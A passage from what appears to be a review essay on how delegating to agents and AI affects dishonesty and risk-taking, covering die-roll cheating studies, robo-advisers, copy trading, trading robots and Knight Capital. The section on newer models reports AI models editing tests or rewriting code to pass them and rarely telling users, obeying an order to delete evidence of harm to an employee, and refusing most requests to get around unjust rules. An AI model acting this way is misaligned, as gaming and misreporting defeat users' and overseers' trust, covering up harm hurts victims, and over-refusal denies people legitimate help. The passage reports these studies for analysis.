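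The experiments also measure dishonesty rather than risk-taking. A participant who falsely reports a six gains a few cents for certain, with no risk of a loss. The results therefore show that people who delegate are more willing to gain at someone else's expense, but not that they would accept, say, a 1% chance of a disaster. A real tax cheat can be caught, and someone who no longer feels guilty may still fear a fine. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts real dishonesty such as dodging fares on public transport, but that evidence comes from people who report for themselves, not people who instruct a machine.

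People might be less afraid of being caught when they delegate to a machine, even though it leaves a record of their instructions. Rahwan observes that a log containing the words "maximize my profit" can't show whether the user meant them innocently or as a hint to cheat.

### Newer models

Köbis and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the die-roll or tax task with models from 2026, but several related tests show that recent models differ greatly from one another.

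In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) asked 16 models to monitor employees' messages at an imaginary company. An employee discovered fraud, confronted the chief executive and then sent a message from the basement, injured and asking for help. The chief executive ordered the model to delete everything the employee had written that day. Over ten runs each, the models obeyed in 105 of 160. GPT-5.2, o3 and two Claude models always refused, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Each of the other 12 obeyed in at least half of its runs.

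Both studies tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It complied with none of the requests to cover up a violent crime, but with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. So a recent model that refuses to help with serious crimes may still help a user hide a little income.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 configurations of newer models on requests for help getting around a rule. The models almost always refused when the rule was legitimate, which suggests that explicit requests to cheat may now fail more often than they did in 2024. But they also refused about 75% of the time when the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, so stricter guardrails can also block requests that users have good reason to make.

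Some recent models also cheat when nobody has asked them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because a test was wrong. Two Claude models never cheated, but the other three cheated in about 73% of their attempts. When they cheated, they edited the test or rewrote their program to pass it, and they clearly explained the problem to the user only 27% of the time. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by about 76%. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar divide among agents working in teams. When a teammate stayed silent, two Claude models never cheated, while five models from other developers cheated 78% to 100% of the time.

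A demanding but innocent goal can be enough to make one of these models cheat, without any hint from the principal, who may never find out. If developers train models to refuse explicit requests to cheat but not to avoid shortcuts of their own, the vaguest instructions will be the most likely to produce dishonest results. These are also the instructions that people in the die-roll experiments felt most comfortable giving.

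### Would anyone choose an honest agent?

Köbis warns in the interview that AI systems that comply with questionable requests may attract more users than stricter ones. If so, developers have less reason to build strict guardrails.

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) describe how a strict agent can benefit its owner by making the owner's promises believable. In their model, two people can each cooperate or exploit the other. In one example, both earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person earns 0 and the other earns 5. Selfish people care only about these earnings. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get additional satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate but don't want to cooperate with someone who will exploit them.

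Nobody can see which type the other person is. Each chooses either a "moral" AI agent, which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one, and both see the other's choice before acting. Suppose everyone starts with unrestricted agents and too few people are conditional cooperators for them to trust one another. A conditional cooperator who switches to a moral agent gains 5 on meeting another conditional cooperator, because the outcome improves from 1 to 3 plus the satisfaction of 3. On meeting a selfish person, the switch costs 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, switching is worthwhile when

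5x > 1 − x

or when x is more than one sixth. Without moral agents, cooperation would require x to be at least one half.

Moral agents therefore allow cooperation in populations where distrust would otherwise prevent it. But selfish people never choose them, and exploit those who do. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 60% of those cooperators use moral agents. These users earn 1 on average, not counting their satisfaction, while the other conditional cooperators earn 1.4 and selfish people earn 1.8.

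Ao and Wu assume that types of people who earn more become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators then falls towards one sixth, and the use of moral agents falls to zero. If people can't always see which agent the other side uses, moral agents are less useful and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling slightly earlier. It falls further if the agents' restrictions occasionally fail, because the chance to exploit someone now and then keeps these agents attractive for longer.

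Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted agent can prevent the decline, because it gives even selfish people a reason to adopt a moral agent. Everyone can then cooperate and earn 3, although the model also allows worse outcomes in which selfish people still do better.

The model is purely theoretical, and its prediction depends on the assumption that higher earnings make selfishness spread. It also applies only where the other side can reward honesty. The Red Cross in the tax task could not treat honest participants better, so they would have gained no advantage from using an agent that could not lie. A real tax office could reward honesty by auditing fewer returns from software that cannot under-report income.

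## Do investors and trading firms take more risk when they delegate?

Unlike the cheating experiments, investment experiments can show whether people accept more risk when they delegate, because the researchers set the odds of every asset and know how much risk each participant takes. Investors also usually bear all of their agent's losses, which means their share of the harm, s, is 1 in the decision rule. If they still take more risk through an agent, it must be for some reason other than passing the harm to someone else.

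### How trust could make risk easier to bear

Many people pay professionals to invest for them even though this tends to cost them money. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites estimates that the average mutual fund trails passive investments by about 0.67 percentage points a year after fees. Investors who also pay brokers and advisers may trail an index fund by as much as 2 points.

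Gennaioli and colleagues think these clients are buying peace of mind. Nervous investors want someone they trust to handle a decision they don't understand, just as patients want a doctor they trust even for routine treatment. In their account, this trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising rather than the manager's past results.

In their model, an investor values a portfolio at

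E(c) − (a/2)Var(c)

where E(c) is the average amount the investor will end up with, Var(c) is the variance, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around that average, and a is the investor's anxiety about taking risk with a particular manager. More trust means a lower a. If risky assets pay R more than a bank account on average, with variance V, and the manager charges a fee f, the best share of wealth to put into them is

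x = (R − f)/(aV).

Suppose R is 4% and V is 0.04, so returns typically land about 20 percentage points from their average. An investor with an anxiety of 4 would put 25% of her wealth into risky assets on her own. With a manager who halves her anxiety and charges 1%, she would put in 37.5%. After the fee, her average gain over a bank account rises from 1% to 1.125% of her wealth, and she is better off by her own valuation. Gennaioli and colleagues assume, more simply, that investors are too anxious to take any risk alone, but their results require only that people take more risk with a manager.

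In this model, delegation makes each investment decision riskier, but the risk isn't excessive because the investor bears all of it and prefers it to the alternative. The risk can become excessive if investors have mistaken beliefs, such as the belief in the late 1990s that internet stocks would keep soaring. A trusted manager can charge high fees for the fashionable assets clients want, and so has good reason to go along with the mistake.

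*Trust and Delegated Investing* (Weber, Germann and Loos) tested the theory in a laboratory. It measured each money manager's trustworthiness by how much the manager had returned to the other player in an earlier trust game. Investors took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more. This supports the link between trust and risk, but it compares one manager with another, so it doesn't show that people take more risk with a manager than alone.

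### Asking an agent for more risk

*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to that comparison. In the study, 550 members of the Swedish public made 25 investment decisions, each time dividing 100 kronor (about $11) among two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. Participants then rated the risk they had taken, from 1 for none to 4 for the maximum return. They learned only afterwards that they could replace their own decisions with an agent's.

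Holzmeister and colleagues randomly assigned the type of agent each participant could delegate to. 38% of participants delegated when the agent was an investment algorithm, 26% when it was a finance professional who would earn the same as the client, and 17% when it was a professional on a flat fee. People who trusted their assigned type of agent were more likely to delegate. Across the whole sample, so were people who said they blamed others for their own accidents. Participants' stated willingness to take financial risks made no detectable difference to whether they delegated.

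The 148 people who delegated also chose a level of risk for the agent, on the same scale from 1 to 4. They asked for 2.84 on average, although they had rated their own decisions at 2.58. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't large. Holzmeister and colleagues programmed the algorithm to move in equal steps from the safest portfolio at level 1 to the one with the highest average return at level 4, so an increase of 0.26 would move a portfolio about 9% of the way from one end to the other.

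The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it measures the risk people requested against the risk they thought they had taken, which may differ from the risk they actually took. Second, nobody had the chance to make the 25 decisions again without an agent, so some participants may have requested more risk because they decided, looking back, that they had been too cautious.

### Copying the winners

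On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, an investor can link their account to another user's, and the platform automatically repeats that user's trades. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) reproduced the main features of these platforms with 176 students in Heidelberg.

Each student chose one of four assets, from a safe one to a very risky one, and could sell it at any point over 40 periods. The riskiest asset grew fastest but had a 4% chance of crashing in each period, so anyone who held it to the end had about an 80% chance of a crash. The students then chose again. One group received no new information. Another saw a ranking of 80 earlier participants by profit, with the assets each had held. A third saw the same ranking with a button for copying any of those participants.

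| What students had in the second round | Students | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranking of earlier participants | 48 | 47.9% |
| Ranking and a copy button | 48 | 65%, including those who copied someone who had held it |

Of the 48 students with a copy button, 17 used it. Twelve of the 17 copied the top-ranked person, and 15 copied someone who had held the riskiest asset.

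A ranking by profit favours people who took big risks and were lucky. Suppose 50 traders put their money in a savings account that pays 5%, and another 50 take a gamble that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40%. The two options have the same average return, but about 25 of the gamblers will fill the top places and the rest of the gamblers will be at the bottom. Anyone who looks only at the top will conclude that gambling earns more than saving. In the experiment, 29% of the students with a copy button never looked beyond the top five, compared with 4% of those who had only the ranking.

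Nearly half of the increase in risk came from the ranking alone, which involves no delegation. The copy button may have added the rest, but the gap between 23 and 31 students out of 48 could be due to chance.

Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk, because people chose assets that didn't suit their own preferences. Each student had picked one of four lotteries before the investment task, and judging by those picks, only one of the 48 students with a copy button should have wanted the riskiest asset. But the lottery picks probably make the students look too cautious. In the first round, when there was nobody to copy, 22% of all students chose the riskiest asset, compared with under 2% predicted from their lottery picks. The group that received no new information is a better comparison, and it still took much less risk than the others.

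In that group, members had nobody to copy or delegate to, and the share who chose the riskiest asset still rose from 15% in the first round to 32.5% in the second. People may want more risk the second time simply because they have become familiar with the task, so Holzmeister and colleagues' result needs a comparison without an agent.

Students who made more cautious lottery choices were more likely to copy. People who dislike risk may find investment decisions unpleasant and be glad to leave them to someone who seems to know better. They may then end up with more risk than bolder people who choose for themselves.

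Copiers also give up control over how much risk they take. The top-ranked trader unexpectedly switched to a much safer asset in the second round and did fairly well with it. The 12 students who had copied that trader therefore took less risk than they had probably intended, and the group with a copy button earned the most on average. They could just as easily have copied someone who switched to a riskier asset.

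Real platforms give leading traders a reason to gamble. When Apesteguia and colleagues wrote, eToro paid popular traders up to 2% a year of the money their followers used to copy them. A trader who makes a risky bet and wins may attract thousands of followers, but doesn't share their losses if the next bet fails. This is standard moral hazard, which harms the followers, who are the principals here.

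### Paying someone else to call heads or tails

If people delegate because it makes risk more acceptable, they should delegate more when a decision involves choosing how much risk to take. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) tested this with 589 British investors recruited online. Investors could make a decision themselves or pay to use the choice of one of five earlier participants. In the easiest task, they chose between two gambles on a fair coin that were identical except that one paid more on heads and the other on tails. Both gambles were equally risky, and no expert could choose better than anyone else. In a harder task, investors chose among six gambles with different risks, and in the hardest, they divided their money among such gambles.

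The table shows how many people delegated when they saw ratings of the earlier participants' skill and appetite for risk, but not their earnings.

| Task | Delegated at a cost of 10 pence | Delegated at a cost of £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two equivalent gambles | 54% | 44% |
| Choose among six gambles | 60% | 41% |
| Divide money among several gambles | 71% | 60% |

More than two in five investors in one experiment were willing to pay £1, about 15% of average earnings, to have a stranger choose heads or tails for them. Freer and colleagues attribute this to blame shifting, which they define broadly to include avoiding regret and disliking decisions. Saving effort explains little of it, because the delegation rate was only about 7 percentage points lower in a second experiment, where 200 other investors had to complete each task before they could delegate it.

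Freer and colleagues found no evidence that people delegate to make risk more acceptable. Across all versions of the first experiment, replacing the two equivalent gambles with six different ones raised delegation by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Investors also did not tend to pick agents with a greater appetite for risk than their own.

The information investors saw did affect which agents they chose. Some saw the agents' past earnings but not their skill ratings, and over 90% of those who delegated picked one of the highest earners. These earnings reflected mostly luck, as the instructions had hinted. When Freer and colleagues hid earnings and showed skill instead, about twice as large a share of investors chose the most cautious agent. A platform could therefore reduce the risk its users take by changing what its rankings show, without restricting any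 trade.

### Why people delegate and how much risk they ask for

These seemingly conflicting results come from experiments that tested different things. Freer and colleagues mainly measured whether people delegate. Their investors could choose an agent but couldn't tell the agent how much risk to take. Holzmeister and colleagues asked people who had already decided to delegate how much risk they wanted. To explain the difference in results, Freer and colleagues suggest that someone may hand over a decision to avoid regret and then, when asked to name a level of risk, choose a higher one than before.

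The copy-trading result could occur even if delegation doesn't make risk more acceptable. A student who copied the top earner may have wanted a high return and mistaken luck for skill. Freer and colleagues' investors did much the same when they could see earnings. In both experiments, the agent's visible success influenced how much risk people took on, whatever their reason for delegating.

The evidence against the anxiety theory is also weaker than it looks. In Gennaioli and colleagues' model, a trusted manager makes even a fixed amount of risk easier to bear, so a nervous investor might pay someone to take an unavoidable gamble for them. Some of the people who paid an agent to choose heads or tails may have had this motive. The agents were also strangers whom investors knew only through a few ratings, while Gennaioli and colleagues had in mind trust that comes from familiarity and personal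 contact. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people delegate in order to take bigger risks, but not against the idea that a trusted adviser makes them more willing to do so.

Clients don't always get the level of risk they request. Freer and colleagues cite a further analysis of the Swedish data in which finance professionals built portfolios that overlapped considerably, even when clients had asked for different levels of risk. The algorithm converted each level into a fixed portfolio. A client who asks for more risk will therefore get it more reliably from such a program than from a person, who may interpret the request in their own way.

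### Robo-advisers and the choice to stay invested

Some automated services don't let clients set the level of risk directly. A *robo-adviser* typically asks about a client's goals and attitude to risk, works out a suitable portfolio, and adjusts it as prices change. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) ran a ten-week experiment to test what such a service adds.

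Lambrecht and colleagues invited 1,000 people in Britain to manage £50 each and paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. One group invested alone, a second received weekly recommendations from a robo-adviser, and a third had a robo-adviser that carried out its recommendations unless the investor overruled it. The researchers based the recommendations on which of five lotteries each person chose at the start.

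About 80% of people signed up in every group, so offering a robo-adviser did not persuade more people to take part. But it had a large effect on whether they stayed invested. The safest asset, which stood for cash, lost 10% of its value each week, so someone who held nothing else would have finished with about £17.40. By the tenth week, 39% of those investing alone had put all their money into this asset, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose robo-adviser acted for them.

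The robo-adviser increased risk for people who would otherwise have held only cash, though usually not by much. It advised moderately risk-averse people to keep 89% in cash from the fourth week onwards and split the rest between two assets that offset each other's losses. It also steered people away from an asset that would do worse than a mix of the others whatever happened.

Lambrecht and colleagues measured the benefit using each portfolio's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that the investor would value as highly as the portfolio itself. It was almost £7.50 higher for people whose robo-adviser acted for them than for those investing alone, a large improvement on an initial £50. Recommendations alone helped less, partly because many people did nothing from week to week, which left their portfolios unbalanced. When the robo-adviser acted by default, people who did nothing still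 got the recommended portfolio.

Part of this success follows from how Lambrecht and colleagues defined it. They used the same lottery choice and formula to make the recommendations and to judge the portfolios, so anyone who followed the robo-adviser was bound to do perfectly. If someone's lottery choice didn't reflect what they wanted, their sensible changes to the recommended portfolio would count as mistakes. Among the Heidelberg students, 41% chose an asset riskier than their lottery choice implied, which suggests that such mismatches can happen.

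The experiment also couldn't test whether cheaper advice attracts new investors, because taking part was free in every group. Lambrecht and colleagues describe a field study in which a bank lowered the minimum balance for its robo-adviser, and more middle-class customers then took part. In another field study, people who adopted a robo-adviser took more risk but spread it over more investments. They had chosen to adopt it, so the change may partly reflect what they already wanted.

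So the way a service sets the level of risk matters more than whether a person or a machine does the investing. Investors took more risk when they could specify the level or copy someone who had done well. When a program inferred the level from their earlier choices, their risk stayed close to what those choices implied.

### Traders in charge of their own robots

A robo-adviser mainly affects its own client, but a trading program can also move market prices for everyone else. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when traders control such programs themselves. In most earlier experiments, the researchers controlled them.

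Groups of about eight students in Melbourne traded a stock over 15 periods. The stock paid a dividend averaging 50 cents at the end of each period and was worthless after the last period. Its true value therefore started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period, and the instructions explained this. Even so, traders in this kind of experiment often bid the price far above the true value before the price collapses.

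In 13 of the 17 sessions, participants could use simple trading robots as well as trade by hand. They set a price, and the robot either kept an offer at that price on the market or waited for someone else's offer to reach it. Participants could stop a robot at any time in some sessions, but not until the period ended in others. In a few sessions, they also paid a penalty if they didn't start one quickly.

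Bubbles were as large and as frequent in the sessions with robots as in the sessions without them. In the early periods of the robot sessions, the gaps between buying and selling prices were wider, and sudden crashes and surges were more common. Asparouhova and colleagues had expected the robots to make prices more accurate, because a trader who has to commit to a strategy in advance should think harder about what the stock is worth, especially if the robot can't be stopped.

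Poor coordination could explain these crashes even if nobody wanted more risk. Asparouhova and colleagues had predicted them for this reason, since people choosing a robot have to guess what everyone else's robots will do. A trader who starts a robot with a badly chosen price also makes the market more dangerous for the others, and bears only part of the loss. Participants' total earnings didn't depend on how they traded, so one trader's loss was another's gain.

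Between two thirds and four fifths of all trades involved a robot. Participants who used robots earned more on average only if they also traded by hand, which suggests that the most successful traders didn't leave everything to the robots. The experiment had only four sessions without robots and three for each of the stricter rules, so it could detect only large differences between markets.

### An algorithm that calmed the market

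*Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) found, by contrast, that algorithms made prices steadier in an experiment. The researchers replaced one large human trader in each market with a program they had written. Partway through trading, everyone received news about the asset's value, and the program could react faster than any person.

Corgnet and colleagues tested two trading programs. One offered to buy and sell, as a dealer would, and the other accepted offers that people had already made. Both reduced volatility and brought prices closer to the asset's value.

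The two experiments differ most in who decided how the robots would trade. Corgnet and colleagues wrote programs that responded correctly to the news. Asparouhova and colleagues let participants set the prices, so the robots could trade on mistaken ideas about the stock's value as efficiently as on sound ones. The markets also differed. A fast program can make use of news about an asset's value, but in Asparouhova and colleagues' market everyone knew the true value from the start, and the difficulty was predicting what other participants would do. Neither result therefore shows that automated trading in itself makes markets safer or more dangerous.

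A calmer market can still leave people worse off. Some participants in the Essex experiment valued the asset more than others, so trading could make both sides better off. Markets with only human traders achieved 35% of the possible gains. The program that made offers raised this to 60%, but nearly all of the improvement went to the program. The program that accepted offers left the total about the same, at 43%, and reduced human traders' earnings. When news arrived, it bought or sold at prices that people hadn't had time to change.

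The program that took money from other traders earned 49% more than the helpful one, so a firm choosing between them would have good reason to pick it. Doing so wouldn't make the firm's own trades riskier or the market more volatile. The loss to slower traders is externalised harm in the decision rule, and a regulator who watched only volatility would miss it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

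In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of an error in its trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the loss in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had to install new code on eight servers for a new trading programme on the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that checked whether Power Peg had bought or sold enough, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

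When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. Power Peg began sending out orders to fill them and didn't stop. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. While looking for the cause, its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started to behave like the eighth.

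Knight had missed several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error involving Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

American rules already required such a connection. In 2010 the SEC adopted its *market access rule* for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. They must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

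This was an operational failure rather than moral hazard. Knight bore its own trading losses, which were nearly 40 times the fine, and it survived only because outside investors bought most of the company. It stood to gain almost nothing by skipping a check that would have taken a technician little time. The decision rule assumes the principal estimates the expected harm correctly, and Knight evidently didn't.

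Some of the harm did fall on others. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price movements of over 5%. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. If Knight had lost more than it owned and nobody had rescued it, the firms it traded with might have had to cover part of the loss. A broker deciding how much to spend on controls has little reason to consider that possibility, which is a good argument for making those controls compulsory.

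Automation made Knight's error much more expensive, even though the firm hadn't become more willing to take risks. A human trader who misunderstood 212 orders could have done only limited damage before a colleague noticed. Delegating to fast software can therefore increase the expected harm from each action unless the firm adds equally fast checks.

Knight's software and the robots in these experiments followed fixed instructions. Asparouhova and colleagues distinguish such programs from autonomous algorithms, which can change their strategy as they trade. An AI agent told only to make money would be autonomous in this sense, and its owner might not know how much risk it was taking. A limit on the total position would still restrain it, because the control checks the agent's orders regardless of how the agent chose them.

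## Does having an AI's help make people bolder, and whose appetite for risk prevails?

People often use AI without handing over the decision. A driver who lets the car keep its distance can still brake, and an analyst who gets an agent's advice still signs the recommendation. But the help may change how much risk they take, because they feel safer or more capable, or because the AI recommends a bolder option than they would have chosen. When the agent decides, it may take more or less risk than its principal wanted.

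### Safer cars and faster drivers

*Risk compensation* means behaving less carefully because a safety measure makes you feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts, stronger windscreens and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths, and argued that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit by driving less carefully. Some of his data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being hit.

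Later studies mostly found smaller responses. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav showed in 2003 that American seat belt laws reduced deaths overall, and they found no significant sign that belted drivers had become more dangerous to others. But when a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet, those taxis had about as many accidents as the rest. One likely reason is that drivers feel better brakes every time they stop but rarely notice how well a seat belt works.

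Partial compensation can leave drivers safer and others worse off. Suppose a device cuts a driver's risk of death by 20% at any speed, and drivers respond by taking risks that make all crashes 10% more likely. Their own risk falls by 12%, since 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Pedestrians get no protection from the device, so their risk rises by 10%.

Driver assistance takes over some of the driving as well as adding protection. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied 40 drivers whose cars could hold a set speed and keep their distance from the car ahead. On motorways they were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit with the system on. They chose when to use it, so some may have switched it on because they already meant to drive fast. In 2024 the institute also reported that drivers were more often distracted when using a system that also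 steered, and that it had found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

A driver who sets the cruise control above the limit is much like Holzmeister and colleagues' participants, who asked an investment agent for more risk than they took alone. A driver who looks at a phone is taking less care. Both behaviors make each trip riskier, unless the system's quicker reactions make up for it.

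### Believing in help that isn't there

Real driver assistance changes both the danger and the driver's beliefs, so it's hard to tell which changes behaviour. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) used a sham device, which changes only beliefs. Participants played the Columbia Card Task, in which they turn over face-down cards. Most cards win and a few lose, so turning over more cards gives more chances to win but also raises the risk of a loss.

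Villa and colleagues had thirty people play a card game twice, once believing that a headset was improving their thinking with an inaudible sound and once believing it was off. The headset only recorded brain activity. Players briefly saw the cards before they were shuffled on screen, but keeping track of them was useless because the computer decided what each card was when the player turned it over.

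Players took more risk with the sham device if they expected it to improve their performance, and after the game they still believed it had helped. But the study had only thirty players, and Villa and colleagues couldn't assign how strongly each one believed in the device, so players with high expectations may have differed from the others in some other way.

The supposed device was a brain–computer interface, not an AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had used a sham AI in two experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Participants who believed an AI was adapting word puzzles to help them expected to do better, although it did nothing. The experiments measured expectations, not risk-taking. Robin Welsch, who worked on both this study and the brain–computer interface study, nonetheless says that people are "more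 inclined to take risks" when they believe AI or a brain–computer interface is enhancing them, according to HIIT's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*. That is a plausible inference from the two studies together, but neither tested whether believing in an AI's help makes people take more risks.

If the effect is real, it comes from overconfidence rather than moral hazard. A player who can follow the losing cards should turn over more cards, and these players were mistaken only about whether they could follow them, so they underestimated L in the decision rule. Making them bear a larger share of the losses would not correct that mistake, though it would give them more reason to check whether the device worked.

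### Pumping a balloon with a partner

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task is another standard measure of risk-taking. Each click pumps up a virtual balloon and adds to the player's winnings. The player doesn't know when the balloon will burst, and can stop at any time to keep the winnings but loses them if it bursts first.

*Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how much risk 100 Chinese students took alone, with a human partner and with an AI partner. They took the most risk alone, less with the AI and the least with the human. A second experiment randomly assigned 151 other students to a human or an AI partner, and those with the AI again took more risk.

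In a third experiment, with 199 students, Geng and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.42 for having an AI instead of a human partner. If the two groups were about equal in size, the gap in risk-taking was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The difference between AI and human partners is therefore fairly well supported, at least among students playing this game. The finding that people take even more risk alone depends on the first 100 students, who played all three versions and could easily compare them.

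So the paper's title holds only if the AI replaces a colleague. A manager who used to discuss each investment with a partner may become bolder after replacing that partner with an AI, while one who used to decide alone may become more cautious with an AI's help. Similarly, in the experiments on blame, involving a machine reduced people's responsibility compared with acting alone, but by less than involving another person did.

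Geng and colleagues found that students felt more responsible with an AI than with a human, and that those who felt more responsible took more risk. The feeling of responsibility accounted statistically for about two fifths of the AI's effect on risk-taking, but it may not have caused the boldness, because the researchers measured it without manipulating it. Responsibility here meant how far students saw the task as theirs, not how much they worried about harming someone else. Students may also have held back with a human partner because a burst balloon would disappoint that person.

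When told they had succeeded, students who had worked with an AI took more of the credit than those who had worked with a human, but the two groups accepted about the same responsibility when told they had failed. Someone who succeeds with an AI's help may therefore become overconfident in their own ability, even if much of the success was luck.

### A chatbot and a hidden bomb

Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's thesis, tested whether a chatbot makes people bolder in the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task. In the standard version, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a fixed sum for each, but one box hides a bomb that wipes out the earnings. Someone who opens n boxes has a (100 − n)% chance of avoiding the bomb, so the average number of boxes they are paid for is

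n(100 − n)/100.

Average earnings are highest, at 25, when n is 50. A player who cares only about average earnings should open half the boxes, and one who opens fewer gives up some of those earnings for safety.

Seabra's 138 participants played two rounds with cards in place of boxes, some with a chatbot's help and some without. The chatbot made a difference mainly in the second round, when people who had hit the bomb in the first became more cautious if they were playing alone, but not if they had the chatbot. This could be because those with the chatbot shared responsibility for the loss with it, as Seabra hypothesized. Trust in AI and a tendency to attribute events to outside forces both strengthened the effect, but only marginally.

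The chatbot may also have explained the odds. About 28% of the people who used it made the choice that maximises average earnings, compared with 6% of those who didn't. The bomb's position in one round doesn't help predict its position in the next, so becoming more cautious after a loss is usually a mistake. A chatbot that prevents this mistake makes people take more risk, but not too much.

The result about earlier losses needs to be replicated, because each group had only about 70 people and Seabra then split them into winners and losers. The difference in how many people maximised average earnings is easier to believe, since it amounts to around 19 people against 4 if the groups were equal in size.

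A chatbot could also push people in the other direction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write texts based on different strategies for risky choices. The texts changed readers' preferences in medical, financial and other scenarios. AI help may therefore have no general effect on boldness, because its effect depends largely on what the AI tells people.

### Does an agent know how much risk its principal wants?

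When an AI agent makes a choice for a principal, the principal has to convey how much risk to take, which few people can state exactly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of conveying it. They asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's written instructions. Another received only that person's 13 choices. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would compare their answers with the agents'.

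| What the agent knew about the person | Share of the person's new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |

Past choices conveyed people's preferences slightly but reliably better than instructions did, and two well-chosen past choices did as well as the instructions. The instructions fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the match rose to 73%. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with 240 for people's.

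The baseline of 65% is more striking than the gap between the two methods. Out of 13 choices, an agent that knew nothing about its principal matched about 8.5, and one that knew all the principal's past choices matched 9.6. Most of the agreement therefore came from what the model would have chosen for anyone. Where people disagree about a gamble, an agent's default could easily outweigh a short instruction.

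People are inconsistent when two lotteries are close, so a perfect match is unlikely. A standard economic model fitted to each person's past choices did no better than Claude, at 75%. The match rate doesn't show whether the agents' errors made them too bold or too cautious.

Some preferences are especially hard to put into words. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. In both cases the bigger prize is 80% as likely as the smaller one, so a simple instruction such as "play it safe" won't produce both choices. Three quarters of participants showed at least one pattern like this, and written instructions worked worse for people who showed more of them.

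People were also poor at judging which agent reflected their preferences more accurately. When Ellis and Huang let them choose one of the two to act for them, 56% chose the more accurate agent, leaving out ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A principal may therefore be satisfied with an agent that regularly takes more or less risk than the principal would.

### Taking risks for someone else

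A good human agent might be more careful with other people's money than with their own. Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson found such caution in a 2009 experiment with the *stag hunt*, a game in which two sides each choose between a safe and a risky option. The safe option, Hare, always pays 8. The risky one, Stag, pays 9 if the other side also chooses it and 1 if not. If p is the chance that the other side chooses Stag, then Stag pays more on average when

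9p + (1 − p) > 8

or when p is more than seven eighths. Participants played 15 rounds for themselves and 15 for a pair, with a silent teammate who would get the same result. They chose Stag less often when playing for the pair.

DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, repeated the game with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model chose Stag 61% of the time when it played for itself, almost exactly as often as people had. When it played for a pair, it chose Stag 76% of the time, compared with about 44% for people.

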